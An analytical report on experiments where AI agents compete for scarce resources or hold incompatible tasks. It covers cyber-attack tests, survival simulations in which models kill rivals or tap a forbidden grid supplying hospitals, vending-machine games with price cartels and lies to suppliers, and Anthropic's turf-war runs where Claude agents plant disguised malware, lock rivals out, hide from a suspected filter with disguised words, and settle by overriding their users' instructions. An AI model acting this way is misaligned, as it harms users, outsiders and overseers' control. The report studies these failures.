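Zorz lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines already inside the network. Most importantly, although the software on each machine could block some actions, no person or AI investigated alerts or removed the intruder.

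This last condition is close to the case in Lohn's model where attackers learn and nobody removes them, so extra defences only delay them. The result is strong evidence that current models can work through layered defences unaided. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the defender responded within minutes, especially with an AI agent of its own.

The low cost of each run doesn't measure the offence-defence balance either. Constantin notes that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Comparing that work with the $168 cost of a break-in overstates the advantage of attack, because a company can reuse a good security design on many networks, and the $168 covers only the use of a model that already existed. The fall from $429 to $168 between two versions is more useful, because it shows how quickly an attack of the same kind can get cheaper.

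Some targets still withstand attacks by AI agents. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, including a search for previously unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on challenges in the "Hard" category was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise since September 2026 in real attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined software designed for testing security with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agents worked quickly, searched exhaustively and learned immediately from their failures.

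But the agents were exploiting known kinds of weakness. The NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and it found the attacks noisy and so easy to detect. In Lohn's model, a high chance of detection is one of the most useful things a defender can have. The NCSC warned that attacks might become harder to detect if attackers started to design their tools for stealth.

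David Chismon, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Martin says this is because AI systems that defend networks on their own are still immature. The summary of NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also notes that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely difference is that mistakes harm defenders more. An attacker loses little if its agent crashes a target's payroll system, but a company that lets an agent shut down suspicious programs could crash its own.

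Defenders have made large gains too. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project behind Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. These figures are good news, but they suggest that many flaws remained to be found. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers do best in the middle stage, when both sides are finding many flaws and plenty remain.

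A programmer or an AI agent can rule out some flaws altogether by writing a mathematical proof that software has a certain security property, and a computer can check the proof step by step. This work has usually taken people years. The proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

A proof of this kind protects against an attack no matter how many agents attempt it, and it harms nobody. But it covers only the property it states. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input wouldn't prevent someone from stealing a password, and it wouldn't have corrected the router settings in AISI's test.

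### Organisations that update slowly

Even if defence gains more overall, some defenders could become worse off, because a fix protects only those who install it. In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, an organisation might install only 60% of the fixes its supplier releases. When attacker and supplier each spend 5, the attacker can expect 3.5 usable flaws against this organisation and 2.5 against one that installs every fix. When each spends 10, the attacker can expect 4 against the first organisation and none against the second.

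As both sides invest more, the slow organisation becomes worse off over almost the whole range. The supplier eventually finds every flaw, but so does the attacker, and four of them are still open at the organisation. In practice, fixes can make this worse, because an attacker that hasn't found a flaw can learn about it by studying the update, then attack organisations that haven't installed it.

Defenders may have little time to update. AISI found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. Open models may take longer to match the latest jumps in ability, but a defender with early access to the best models probably has only months to find and fix flaws before many more attackers can search for them equally well.

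Many organisations are badly placed to use that time. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to old weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit. A hospital with equipment it can't easily replace, for example, may stay vulnerable long after its suppliers have fixed the problem.

The same can happen to agents that share a machine. Their developers may update them every day while the machine's owner leaves the operating system unchanged for a year. If the operating system has a known flaw that lets anyone gain administrator rights, neither agent can rely on the permissions meant to keep them apart. Each then has a reason to exploit the flaw before the other does, even if it wants those rights only to protect its own work.

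## Do language-model agents attack each other when resources run short?

Some language-model agents do attack each other when resources run short, at least in simulations that list attack as an option and reward it. Others share what they have or run out without harming anyone. Their behavior seems to depend heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions, and more scarcity doesn't always make them more aggressive. The simulations mostly show single attacks rather than an arms race, in which agents would keep responding to each other's attacks with better ones.

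### A simulated world with a kill command

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) ask whether agents will kill for food when nobody has told them to survive. They placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid, following the design of Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs roam a landscape and collect sugar.

Each agent has energy. Moving uses 2 units, staying put uses 1 and producing offspring uses 150, while reaching a food source adds 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies permanently. Agents see a small area around them and keep notes from their last three steps. They can send messages, give each other energy or attack. An attack kills the target and gives its energy to the attacker.

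The instructions contain these rules but no goal. However, they include the option to "attack and kill other agents" to get energy. At every step, each agent is also asked to describe its "thoughts and feelings" before it acts.

In a world with food and up to 60 agents, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked other agents, and GPT-4o's agents also shared energy often. The researchers then tried a much harsher test, with two agents side by side, 20 units of energy each and no food. Killing the other agent would let the attacker stay still for at most 20 more turns. In a second version, the researchers added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game.

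GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of the standard trials and the two Gemini models in 50%, while GPT-4.1 and the Claude models never attacked. Calling the situation a game cut GPT-4o's rate to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and their averages and spreads fit six trials per model and version. The table therefore gives counts out of six.

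| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack when told it is a game | Trials with sharing | Trials with sharing when told it is a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

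Some agents announced their attacks in advance. One wrote to its target, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

### What six trials can show

Six trials per model are enough to suggest that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behave differently in this test. If both models attacked equally often, shuffling their twelve results would produce a gap this large only about 1.5% of the time.

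The effect of the game sentence on GPT-4o is less certain. By the same method, a gap of five attacks to one would occur by chance about 8% of the time. It is also the largest change among eight models, and testing more models makes it more likely that one will show a big change by chance.

No attacks in six trials is weak evidence that a model is harmless. A model that attacks in 30% of trials would still make no attacks in six trials about 12% of the time. Three attacks in six trials are compatible with a true attack rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

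In Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, GPT-4o was the only model that attacked in over 80% of trials. GPT-4.1, which is newer, and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. These results give little reason to expect aggression to rise as models improve, although Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive and attribute the rate of over 80% to "the strongest models".

### Does scarcity make agents more aggressive?

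The two-agent test had no version with plenty of food, so it can't show that hunger caused the attacks. Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues varied the food supply in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*. They started each run with 50 GPT-4o mini agents and one of six densities of sugar. An agent could attack a neighbour, and the loser died while the winner took all the loser's sugar. Attacks made up about 4% to 5% of decisions where sugar was scarce and 2% to 3% where it was plentiful.

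Scarcity therefore raised aggression slightly, but it remained low. GPT-4o mini is also one of the models that never attacked in Masumori and Ikegami's trials. Behaviour this rare would easily go unseen in six short trials with two agents, but it could still do a lot of damage in a large population that runs for a long time.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports the opposite trend in the number of attacks. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food, traded and fought on a 9 by 9 grid. Pasichnyk kept the food supply constant and changed how much each agent had to eat per turn.

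| Food each agent needs per turn | Completed trades | Attacks | Turns the game lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 |

Trades rose to a peak of 29 and then fell, which Pasichnyk interprets as moderate pressure pushing agents to cooperate and extreme pressure stopping them. Much of the fall occurred because agents that starve early have less time to trade or fight. Agents took only 201 actions at the highest pressure, compared with 648 at the lowest. Attacks fell from 12% or 13% of actions at the lowest pressure to about 9% at the highest, while completed trades rose from just under 2% to 4%. Most settings had only one run, so the peak could be due to chance.

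A Claude model attacked dozens of times per game in Pasichnyk's simulated world, but no Claude model attacked in Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent trials. The two studies used different Claude models and different rules. In Pasichnyk's game, an attack wounded the target, and agents could attack repeatedly. Results from one simulated world are not enough to call a model peaceful.

Two other studies tested whether agents would harm people. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, ran 570 simulations with 11 models. In each simulation, four copies of one model had to last 13 turns, and each copy used one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give each other power or tap a grid. They were forbidden to use the grid, which their instructions described as supplying hospitals and homes. Agents running on Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it an average of 19.7 times per run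 when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce, out of at most 52 actions.

Five of the 11 models changed their use of the grid significantly with the amount of power available. But Qwen's agents often broke the rule even when each started with enough power to last the whole game, so scarcity made an existing problem worse. Agents almost never gave each other power. Models that avoided harm by leaving the grid alone still shared poorly. Their agents often died, although in the scarcest setting all four could have lived by drawing 2.5 units each from the battery.

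Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Survival Games*, put one robot and two simulated humans in a cut-off town with a fixed stock of food. They told the robot that avoiding death was its top priority and that it was able to rob or steal, but no robot killed or stole in the main test. Robots running on DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.33 ethical violations per run, mostly spying, while those running on GPT-4o committed none.

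Three runs per model are thin evidence, and the robots weren't really short of food. DeepSeek-R1's robots died with about 8 of their 15 units uneaten, and GPT-4o's with 12, because they didn't eat enough each day. Chen and colleagues then gave the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the other human 100, and asked the models to plan the robot's day. Ten plans by DeepSeek-R1 contained 36 violations, including 17 of stealing, while o4-mini, a newer model than GPT-4o mini, produced two. Adding an instruction to behave ethically eliminated all the violations. The extreme inequality may have led the models to plan thefts, but no robot carried out the plans.

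### Whether an attack pays

An agent has more reason to attack when it is likely to win and the prize is large. Moroni and colleagues checked whether their agents' choices followed this logic. For each chance to attack a neighbour, they compared the average gain from a fight with the sugar in the best free square the agent could see:

Gain from attacking = (chance of winning × target's sugar) − (chance of losing × attacker's own sugar)

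The side with more sugar nearly always won. Agents attacked in 1.41% of the opportunities where attacking was the better choice and 1.03% of those where it wasn't. The difference is small but very unlikely to be luck, because there were 376,419 opportunities in all.

The agents did not know how much sugar their neighbours had, or that sugar determined who won a fight. Moroni and colleagues suggest that the agents guessed at a rival's strength or learned from earlier fights. But the same pattern could appear without any judgement of strength if some agents fought more than others, because past winners would tend to be rich.

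Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, tested whether agents would harm others when they gained nothing from it. Five small open models answered quiz questions to earn energy and used some up with every token they generated. An agent that reached zero stopped until another donated energy to it. In one version, an agent could use 10 units of energy to cancel the reward for a job, no matter which agent did the job. Only Qwen3-8B used this option. It did so four times across all runs, and only when instructed to maximise its own energy.

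That is reassuring about pointless sabotage, but it provides little evidence about sabotage that benefits the saboteur. Cancelling a job used up the saboteur's energy and earned it none, and the goal didn't reward being ahead of the others. Masumori and Ikegami's attackers, by contrast, took everything their victims had.

The goal in the instructions also affected donations far more than scarcity did. When Hansen and colleagues told agents to maximise their own energy, no agent donated in the basic version. When they told agents to maximise the group's energy, one model used 29% of its actions to donate, and gave away so much that it shut down in two of five runs. Halving the number of jobs changed neither result much. The scarcity version did not include sabotage, so the study can't show whether scarcity would have led agents to use it more.

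Agents also competed in less visible ways. Before each round, they advised each other on which job to take, and agents that solved the same job had to split its reward. Agents with selfish instructions more often steered several rivals towards one job while choosing a different one for themselves. Some of this may have been poor planning, but such advice takes little effort and can weaken a rival without the rival noticing.

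### Competition for money

Newer and larger models have competed in Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs. In the simulation, each model runs a vending machine for a year at the same location as its rivals and tries to make as much money as possible. The models can email each other and negotiate with suppliers. They have no command for killing a competitor, so they do most of their harm through lies, threats and deals at customers' expense.

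*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a vending-machine game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation and matched the new price. Sol then asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement. Management answered every complaint with the same noncommittal message and never stepped in.

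The undercutting made financial sense. Each seller earned 65 cents a bottle at $2.15 and 64 cents at $2.14. If three machines had been sharing the customers equally and the cheapest took them all, Sol would have tripled its sales by giving up one cent a bottle. The sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma, and nobody enforced their agreement.

Customers gain from such price cuts, so the cartel was the more harmful part. The truce between rivals was also collusion against the people who bought the drinks, so peace between agents can harm others.

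Claude models have behaved very differently from one version to the next. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 started or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, for example by making up lower prices that it said another supplier had charged. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

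Training may explain much of this variation. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude began to lie, form cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds after Anthropic introduced new training. According to Anderson, Anthropic blamed business-specific training and training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8.

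Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. It found none of the deception that Andon Labs had seen in those models. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model a step back toward the earlier ones.

If Anthropic's explanation is right, training meant to protect Claude from exploitation helped make it threaten and deceive others, which bears directly on the security dilemma. Anthropic removed that training and the business training at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

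A model could succeed without misconduct. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it had the highest average in the version of the test without rivals, at $15,515. But the better-behaved Opus 5.5 earned less in that version than Opus 5 ($9,235 against $11,182). Andon Labs also found Opus 4.8 better behaved and less profitable than its predecessors. A developer who selected only for profit could therefore have kept the worse-behaved Claude models.

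*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do when they start to lose money. The agents ran small companies in a simulated supply chain, where many went bankrupt. Financial pressure could change which tools the agents used and how often, and the options they were offered for escaping it included illegal trade. The team repeated the experiments in December 2026 with 16 newer models. As with the forbidden power grid, the danger is that agents short of a resource may harm outsiders, even if they leave their rivals alone.

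### A survival drive, a role or a product of training?

Masumori and Ikegami argue that models pick up a survival instinct from human writing, which is full of people finding food, protecting themselves and assessing rivals. In their simulations, agents also gathered food and reproduced without being told to. The design of the simulations weakens this evidence, because the instructions listed only a few actions and required agents to choose one at every step. An agent with plenty of energy might well choose "reproduce" from that list without any drive to have offspring.

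Another experiment by Masumori and Ikegami makes it less likely that a single survival drive explains the agents' behavior. They told agents to fetch a treasure, and in one version the route crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed for energy in half of the two-agent trials, kept going in every poison trial. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept going in only a third, though it had given its energy away in nearly all of the two-agent trials. If one drive governed both situations, the models that killed to stay alive should also have been the most careful around poison.

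Turning back may not have been disobedient. The models that kept going got only about half as far north as they did on a safe route, which suggests the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, even an agent whose only goal was the treasure would have had little reason to continue.

The models could still have got the idea of killing for food from human stories. But they all learned from huge amounts of human writing, so that can't explain why their attacks ranged from zero to five in six trials. The obvious candidate explanation is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

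Perhaps the models were playing a role. A prompt about dwindling energy and a nearby rival reads like the start of a survival story, and asking the model for its feelings encourages it to write as a desperate character. Masumori and Ikegami reject one version of this explanation, that GPT-4o attacked because it saw the situation as a game with nothing at stake. They argue that if it had, telling it that it was in a game should not have made it less aggressive. That argument is reasonable, but the added sentence could also have changed the model's role from a starving creature to a good-natured player.

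Other results fit the role explanation better, such as Mohammadi and Yavari's finding that a few lines of text about a character's feelings changed what the character did. After an agent tapped the forbidden grid, they added a message that it felt guilty and wanted to make amends. After an agent cooperated, they added a similar message about satisfaction. Together, these messages cut the rate at which Gemini 2.0 Flash used the grid when power was scarce from 69% to 15%. The agents also began to apologise.

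But agents don't always act out what the prompt suggests. Moroni and colleagues gave each agent a number that stood for its genes and told it that the more two agents' numbers differed, the more aggressive they were toward each other. The difference explained less than 0.1% of the variation in attacks.

On balance, the evidence favours explaining attacks between agents by a mixture of role-playing and training rather than by a fixed drive. A drive should show up whenever an agent is under threat, while a role depends on how someone describes the situation. A coding agent short of memory, for example, has no story about starvation to continue. In the office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models took forbidden shortcuts in only about 5% of runs. But deleting a rival's files does the same damage when the agent is playing a role, and agents can carry unscrupulous habits from training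 into tasks that look nothing like a survival story.

### Single attacks or a build-up?

Most of the survival simulations leave little room for an arms race. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, agents have one kind of attack and can't improve it or build a defence. An attack normally kills its target, so the victim can't respond, though in a single act of retaliation one agent did give a rival's earlier attack as a reason for its own.

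Pasichnyk's game came closer because it allowed a build-up. Agents could train their strength to make their attacks more damaging, or their endurance to survive more. But Pasichnyk counted trades and attacks, and did not measure whether agents that were attacked then trained for the next attack.

Bids for scarce goods give clearer evidence of change over rounds. In *ALYMPICS* (2023), language-model players bid for a resource they needed to survive. When it was scarce, the lowest winning bid rose quickly at first and then fell after about ten days. The early rise was escalation without any attack. The later fall may have come from players dying or running out of money.

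Among recent models, the price dispute between Sol and Opus comes closest to escalation. It began with a broken promise, followed by an accusation, a matching price cut and a demand for disqualification, although neither side developed a better attack. Opus also seems to have changed its approach. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus broke 11 agreements with rivals, far more than the other models did. This evidence comes from only a few games, and a more systematic study would track how each model's behavior changes after a rival cheats it.

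The age of the models also limits what the survival simulations can show about agents in late 2026. Masumori and Ikegami used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and the studies by Pasichnyk and by Moroni and colleagues used models of about the same age. Hansen and colleagues used newer but very small models. The strongest recent models have mostly competed for money, in tests where the worst they could do to a rival was deceive it or drive it out of business. Apart from Anthropic's test of agents with incompatible tasks, there is little evidence of what these models do when they can disable each other.

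## What happened when agents were given incompatible tasks on one machine?

Agents sabotaged each other with every model Anthropic tested, but the outcomes differed widely between models. Almost every run with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never reached a settlement.

Anthropic published the experiment on August 13, 2026. In each run, three copies of one Claude model each worked on their own virtual machine, a simulated computer. A fourth virtual machine held the server side of an application, written in Python. Anthropic told one agent to rewrite this program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript, and told none of them about the others. It carried out 120 runs per model and watched each run for four hours.

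All three agents could write their versions, but only one version could be in use on the shared machine, so an agent that installed its own displaced another's. The agents also had administrator rights on the machine. Unlike the office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, this task made the agents obstacles to one another.

### How the fights developed

The agents had no ready-made way to talk, according to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a critical essay on the experiment. An agent would usually have discovered the others through their effects, such as a different program where its own had been. Anthropic reports that all the models quickly assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them.

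The agents then began to protect their own work and sabotage the others'. They wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rivals' programs, disabled rivals' accounts, and planted harmful code that looked like another agent's. Anthropic describes the sabotage as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

Some agents disguised their programs. One Opus 4.6 agent writing the Rust version planned to make its program look like the TypeScript one so that the TypeScript agent's guard script would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent made its attack script look like a routine system monitor so that rivals would be less likely to find and stop it. Both agents were responding to a rival's defences, which makes this an arms race. The conflict also seems to have escalated, though Anthropic published no measure of how much damage each step did.

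| What agents did or planned | Protective, offensive or both? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put their own version back after a rival replaced it | Both | Recovers the agent's work but removes the rival's |
| Kept stopping rivals' programs | Both | Prevents interference but also halts the rivals' work |
| Disabled rivals' accounts | Both, but mostly offensive | A rival that can't log in can't attack, but can't do its task either |
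| Passed off their own program as a rival's | Mostly protective | Keeps the program running, though it misleads anyone who checks the server |
| Made an attack script look like a system monitor | Offensive | Helps the attack continue |
| Made harmful code look like another agent's | Offensive | Can turn the victim against an agent that did nothing |

Almost every protective step harmed a rival, because keeping one version in service kept the other two out. A harmless backup of the code would not have completed anyone's task. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents would choose harmless protection if it worked.

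### Why did the agents fight?

The agents' goals conflicted. An agent that left a rival's version in place would fail at its own task, even if it was sure the rival had good intentions. This differs from a pure security dilemma, in which every party would be content if the others left it alone.

That conflict explains why the agents couldn't all succeed, but not why they turned to malware. An agent that can't finish a task can stop and report the problem. Anthropic suggests that agents may take instructions too literally. Someone who asks for new shoes cares about size and price even without mentioning them. Similarly, someone who asks for a program in Go presumably wants colleagues to be able to log in afterwards. Anderson also sees overeagerness as the danger. He expects that as training with rewards becomes more aggressive, subtler mistakes could set off conflicts, even between agents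 that are supposed to cooperate.

The agents also misjudged each other's intentions. At the start, none of them meant to harm the others, and each was following an instruction from its own user. Anthropic found that agents sometimes stopped fighting when they recognised this. An early message such as "I have been told to move this program to Go. What have you been told?" could have revealed the conflicting instructions within minutes.

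But it might not have solved the problem. In TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war*, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler says that two agents could cause a security incident because neither understands "the intent or authority of the other". An agent can explain its intent in a message, but that doesn't establish which user has the authority to choose the language. Only the users, or someone above them, could decide that, so three completely honest agents might still not know.

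Other experiments also suggest that being able to send messages is not enough. *CooperBench* (2026) tested pairs of coding agents on shared work and found that messages reduced conflicts between the agents but not their failures. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), several simulated users each had their own agent, and the agents shared resources such as a budget. In one setting, the agents had to place a group food order. Blocking them from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task did. Some of the failures therefore seem to have happened because agents acted before reading their messages.

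The fights among Anthropic's agents probably continued partly because agents expected to be attacked. Once one agent had disabled another's account, the third had good reason to expect the same, whatever its rivals' motives. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' administrator rights and called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the server unusable. An agent whose only goal was a working server could reason the same way and end up attacking first.

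This is therefore best described as a conflict of goals that the agents mistook for hostility and then made worse with their own protective measures. A message at the start might have prevented most of the sabotage, but someone would still have had to choose a language.

### A fight without incompatible goals

Anthropic says that behaviour it saw in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, but does not identify the case. A likely candidate appears in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published two months earlier. The card uses the same unusual term, "multiagent turf wars", for something that automated monitoring found in Anthropic's internal use and testing of Mythos 5.

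The agents in that case were solving maths problems. A fault in the software that launched them sometimes started several in the same folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to a service. Many stopped the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being stopped themselves. Some disguised their programs' names or launched decoys, and some wrote background scripts to stop duplicates.

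The agents got in each other's way, and giving each one a separate folder would have removed much of the problem. The maths problems didn't require any agent to fail, so each could have finished its work if the others had left it alone. This makes the case closer to a security dilemma than Anthropic's later experiment was.

In the maths case, some agents also misunderstood why they were losing their programs. They concluded that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden words and shutting them down, so they began to use disguised vocabulary. They were losing their programs to other copies of the same model, and the filter seems to have had nothing to do with it. Agents in the experiment, by contrast, correctly noticed their rivals but misjudged their motives. A message from a neighbour explaining that they shared a folder would have been especially useful in the maths case.

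The monitoring found only one such case, and Anthropic puts events of this kind at less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. That low overall rate is reassuring, but it is much weaker evidence about how often agents fight when they share a workspace, because most of those outputs probably came from agents that had no rival in theirs.

### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the experiment's runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one refused to go on. It ended in a truce if all three agreed on how to settle the conflict, for example by standing down together. The rest were never settled.

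With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours.

In many of the successful truces, agents apologised in shared files or in the notes attached to their code changes. They removed their malicious programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to intervene. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity but admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program). This suggests that copies of one model can behave differently even when their tasks are very similar, so one aggressive agent may be enough to start a fight.

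Anthropic classified each run by its final state, so the 98% figure for Mythos 5 includes runs that ended in a truce after an attack had succeeded. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout, and all three agreed to a truce. Anthropic says that Mythos-class models often lock out other agents before they resolve a conflict productively, but it gives no separate figure for these runs.

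It is unusual for an agent that has won to give up its advantage. None of the models in Payne's wargames made a concession, although those games rewarded aggression. Restoring access also makes an offer of peace more credible, because it lets the other agents fight back. But a lockout can do lasting damage before anyone reverses it. If the application had been a hospital's booking system, patients could have missed appointments, and an apology would not have undone that.

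Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner. It says the worst results occurred because Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals and so kept escalating.

Another experiment in the same study may help explain why Mythos 5 did better. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. Agents with incompatible tasks face a similar problem, because each knows only its own instruction and they must combine their instructions to understand the conflict. A model that is good at sharing what only it knows should therefore reach a truce more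 often. This connection is plausible, but Anthropic did not test whether one skill led to the other.

Seemant Sehgal, chief executive of the security company BreachLock, told TechRadar that conflict is "a foreseeable outcome" when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act. The start of these runs supports that view. But Mythos 5 agents had the same objectives and means as Sonnet 4.6 agents, so those conditions alone can't determine how a conflict ends.

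### The tournament

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a tournament. They agreed to compare how well the application performed in each language and to keep the winner. In the example Anthropic describes, Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents then handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

The contest favoured Rust because it was based on performance, and Rust programs are generally fast. The Rust agent noted in its reasoning that Rust would probably win, and called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that the others would accept but that would favour Rust, and took care not to be caught choosing them for that reason. Another language might have won a contest on how easily the owner's staff could maintain the code.

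The other two agents could still have been sensible to accept the tournament, even if they knew its rules favoured Rust. In the simplest contest model, three equal rivals use up two thirds of the prize's value by fighting, which leaves each with an average net gain of one ninth of that value. If the tournament takes almost no effort, an agent does better by accepting it than by fighting whenever its chance of winning is above one ninth, or about 11%.

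This calculation doesn't explain why the losers kept their word. They could presumably have resumed the fight after losing, and Anthropic describes nothing that forced them to accept the result. Their restraint is encouraging for peace between agents, but it may not have been what their users wanted.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because the agents' agreement left out two of the three users' requirements. Only one version could be in service, so at least two users would be disappointed whatever the agents did. The stronger objection is that the agents decided which two. They could have run the same comparison, sent the results to the users and left the program alone until someone replied.

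A tournament like this can also be a form of collusion, since the agents cooperated to set aside their users' instructions. Whether it harmed the users depends on what they would have chosen. A user who asked for Go might well prefer a working Rust program to a server that three agents have been fighting over for four hours. Another might need Go because the rest of the company's software depends on it, and only that user would know.

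Anderson also warns that agents that too readily abandon their own tasks for one that a group gives them could be drawn into large-scale collusion, while agents that hold on to their tasks too firmly could end up in turf wars. Anderson adds that OpenAI attributes some of its agents' deference to training that prepared them to work under a coordinating agent. The losers in the tournament surrendered, which avoids turf wars but is also the kind of deference that could lead to collusion. Training agents only to avoid turf wars might make such surrender more common.

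### How far do the results apply elsewhere?

The researchers created the conflict themselves and gave the agents the power to lock each other out. The *Truce* essay points out that both conditions rarely hold in normal use, so the experiment is closer to a stress test. It can show what happens after a conflict starts but not how often conflicts occur, so the 98% is not a forecast for real workplaces. However, the maths case suggests that a small setup error can start a similar conflict.

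With 120 runs per model, the results for this scenario are quite reliable. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a 98% truce rate in a model that usually fights to the end. But the runs are much less informative about other scenarios. The agents might behave differently if the disputed program handled payments, or if one user were clearly the other users' manager. According to the essay, Anthropic published the experiment as a blog post without a formal paper or code, which makes it harder for others to test such variations.

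Anthropic did not publish the agents' full instructions either. Its description includes only the migration task, with no rule about what to do if someone else was changing the same program. Some agents asked for a person anyway. An instruction to stop and ask when two tasks conflict might have prevented many of the fights, much as an instruction to allow shutdown greatly reduced resistance in some of the models that Thorstad discusses. It would also matter whether anyone answered, because an agent that asks for help and hears nothing for hours still faces the same conflict.

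Suspicion of being tested could also have affected the endings. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it may be in a test. Suppressing this awareness in other evaluations did not dramatically change the model's behaviour, so suspicion probably isn't the main reason for the truces. The card also reports that Mythos 5 occasionally takes destructive actions to reach a user's goal, sometimes while its internal activity indicates that it registers them as transgressions. The model may therefore lock out another agent even when it recognises that doing so is wrong.

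All three agents in a run were copies of the same model, which probably made truces easier. If one Mythos 5 agent would accept a proposal, the other two probably would too. In a mixed group, a Mythos 5 agent might restore access to an Opus 4.6 agent that was still escalating, and the Opus 4.6 agent might then lock it out. Real servers may well host agents from several developers, so testing mixed groups would be more useful than doing more runs with identical agents.

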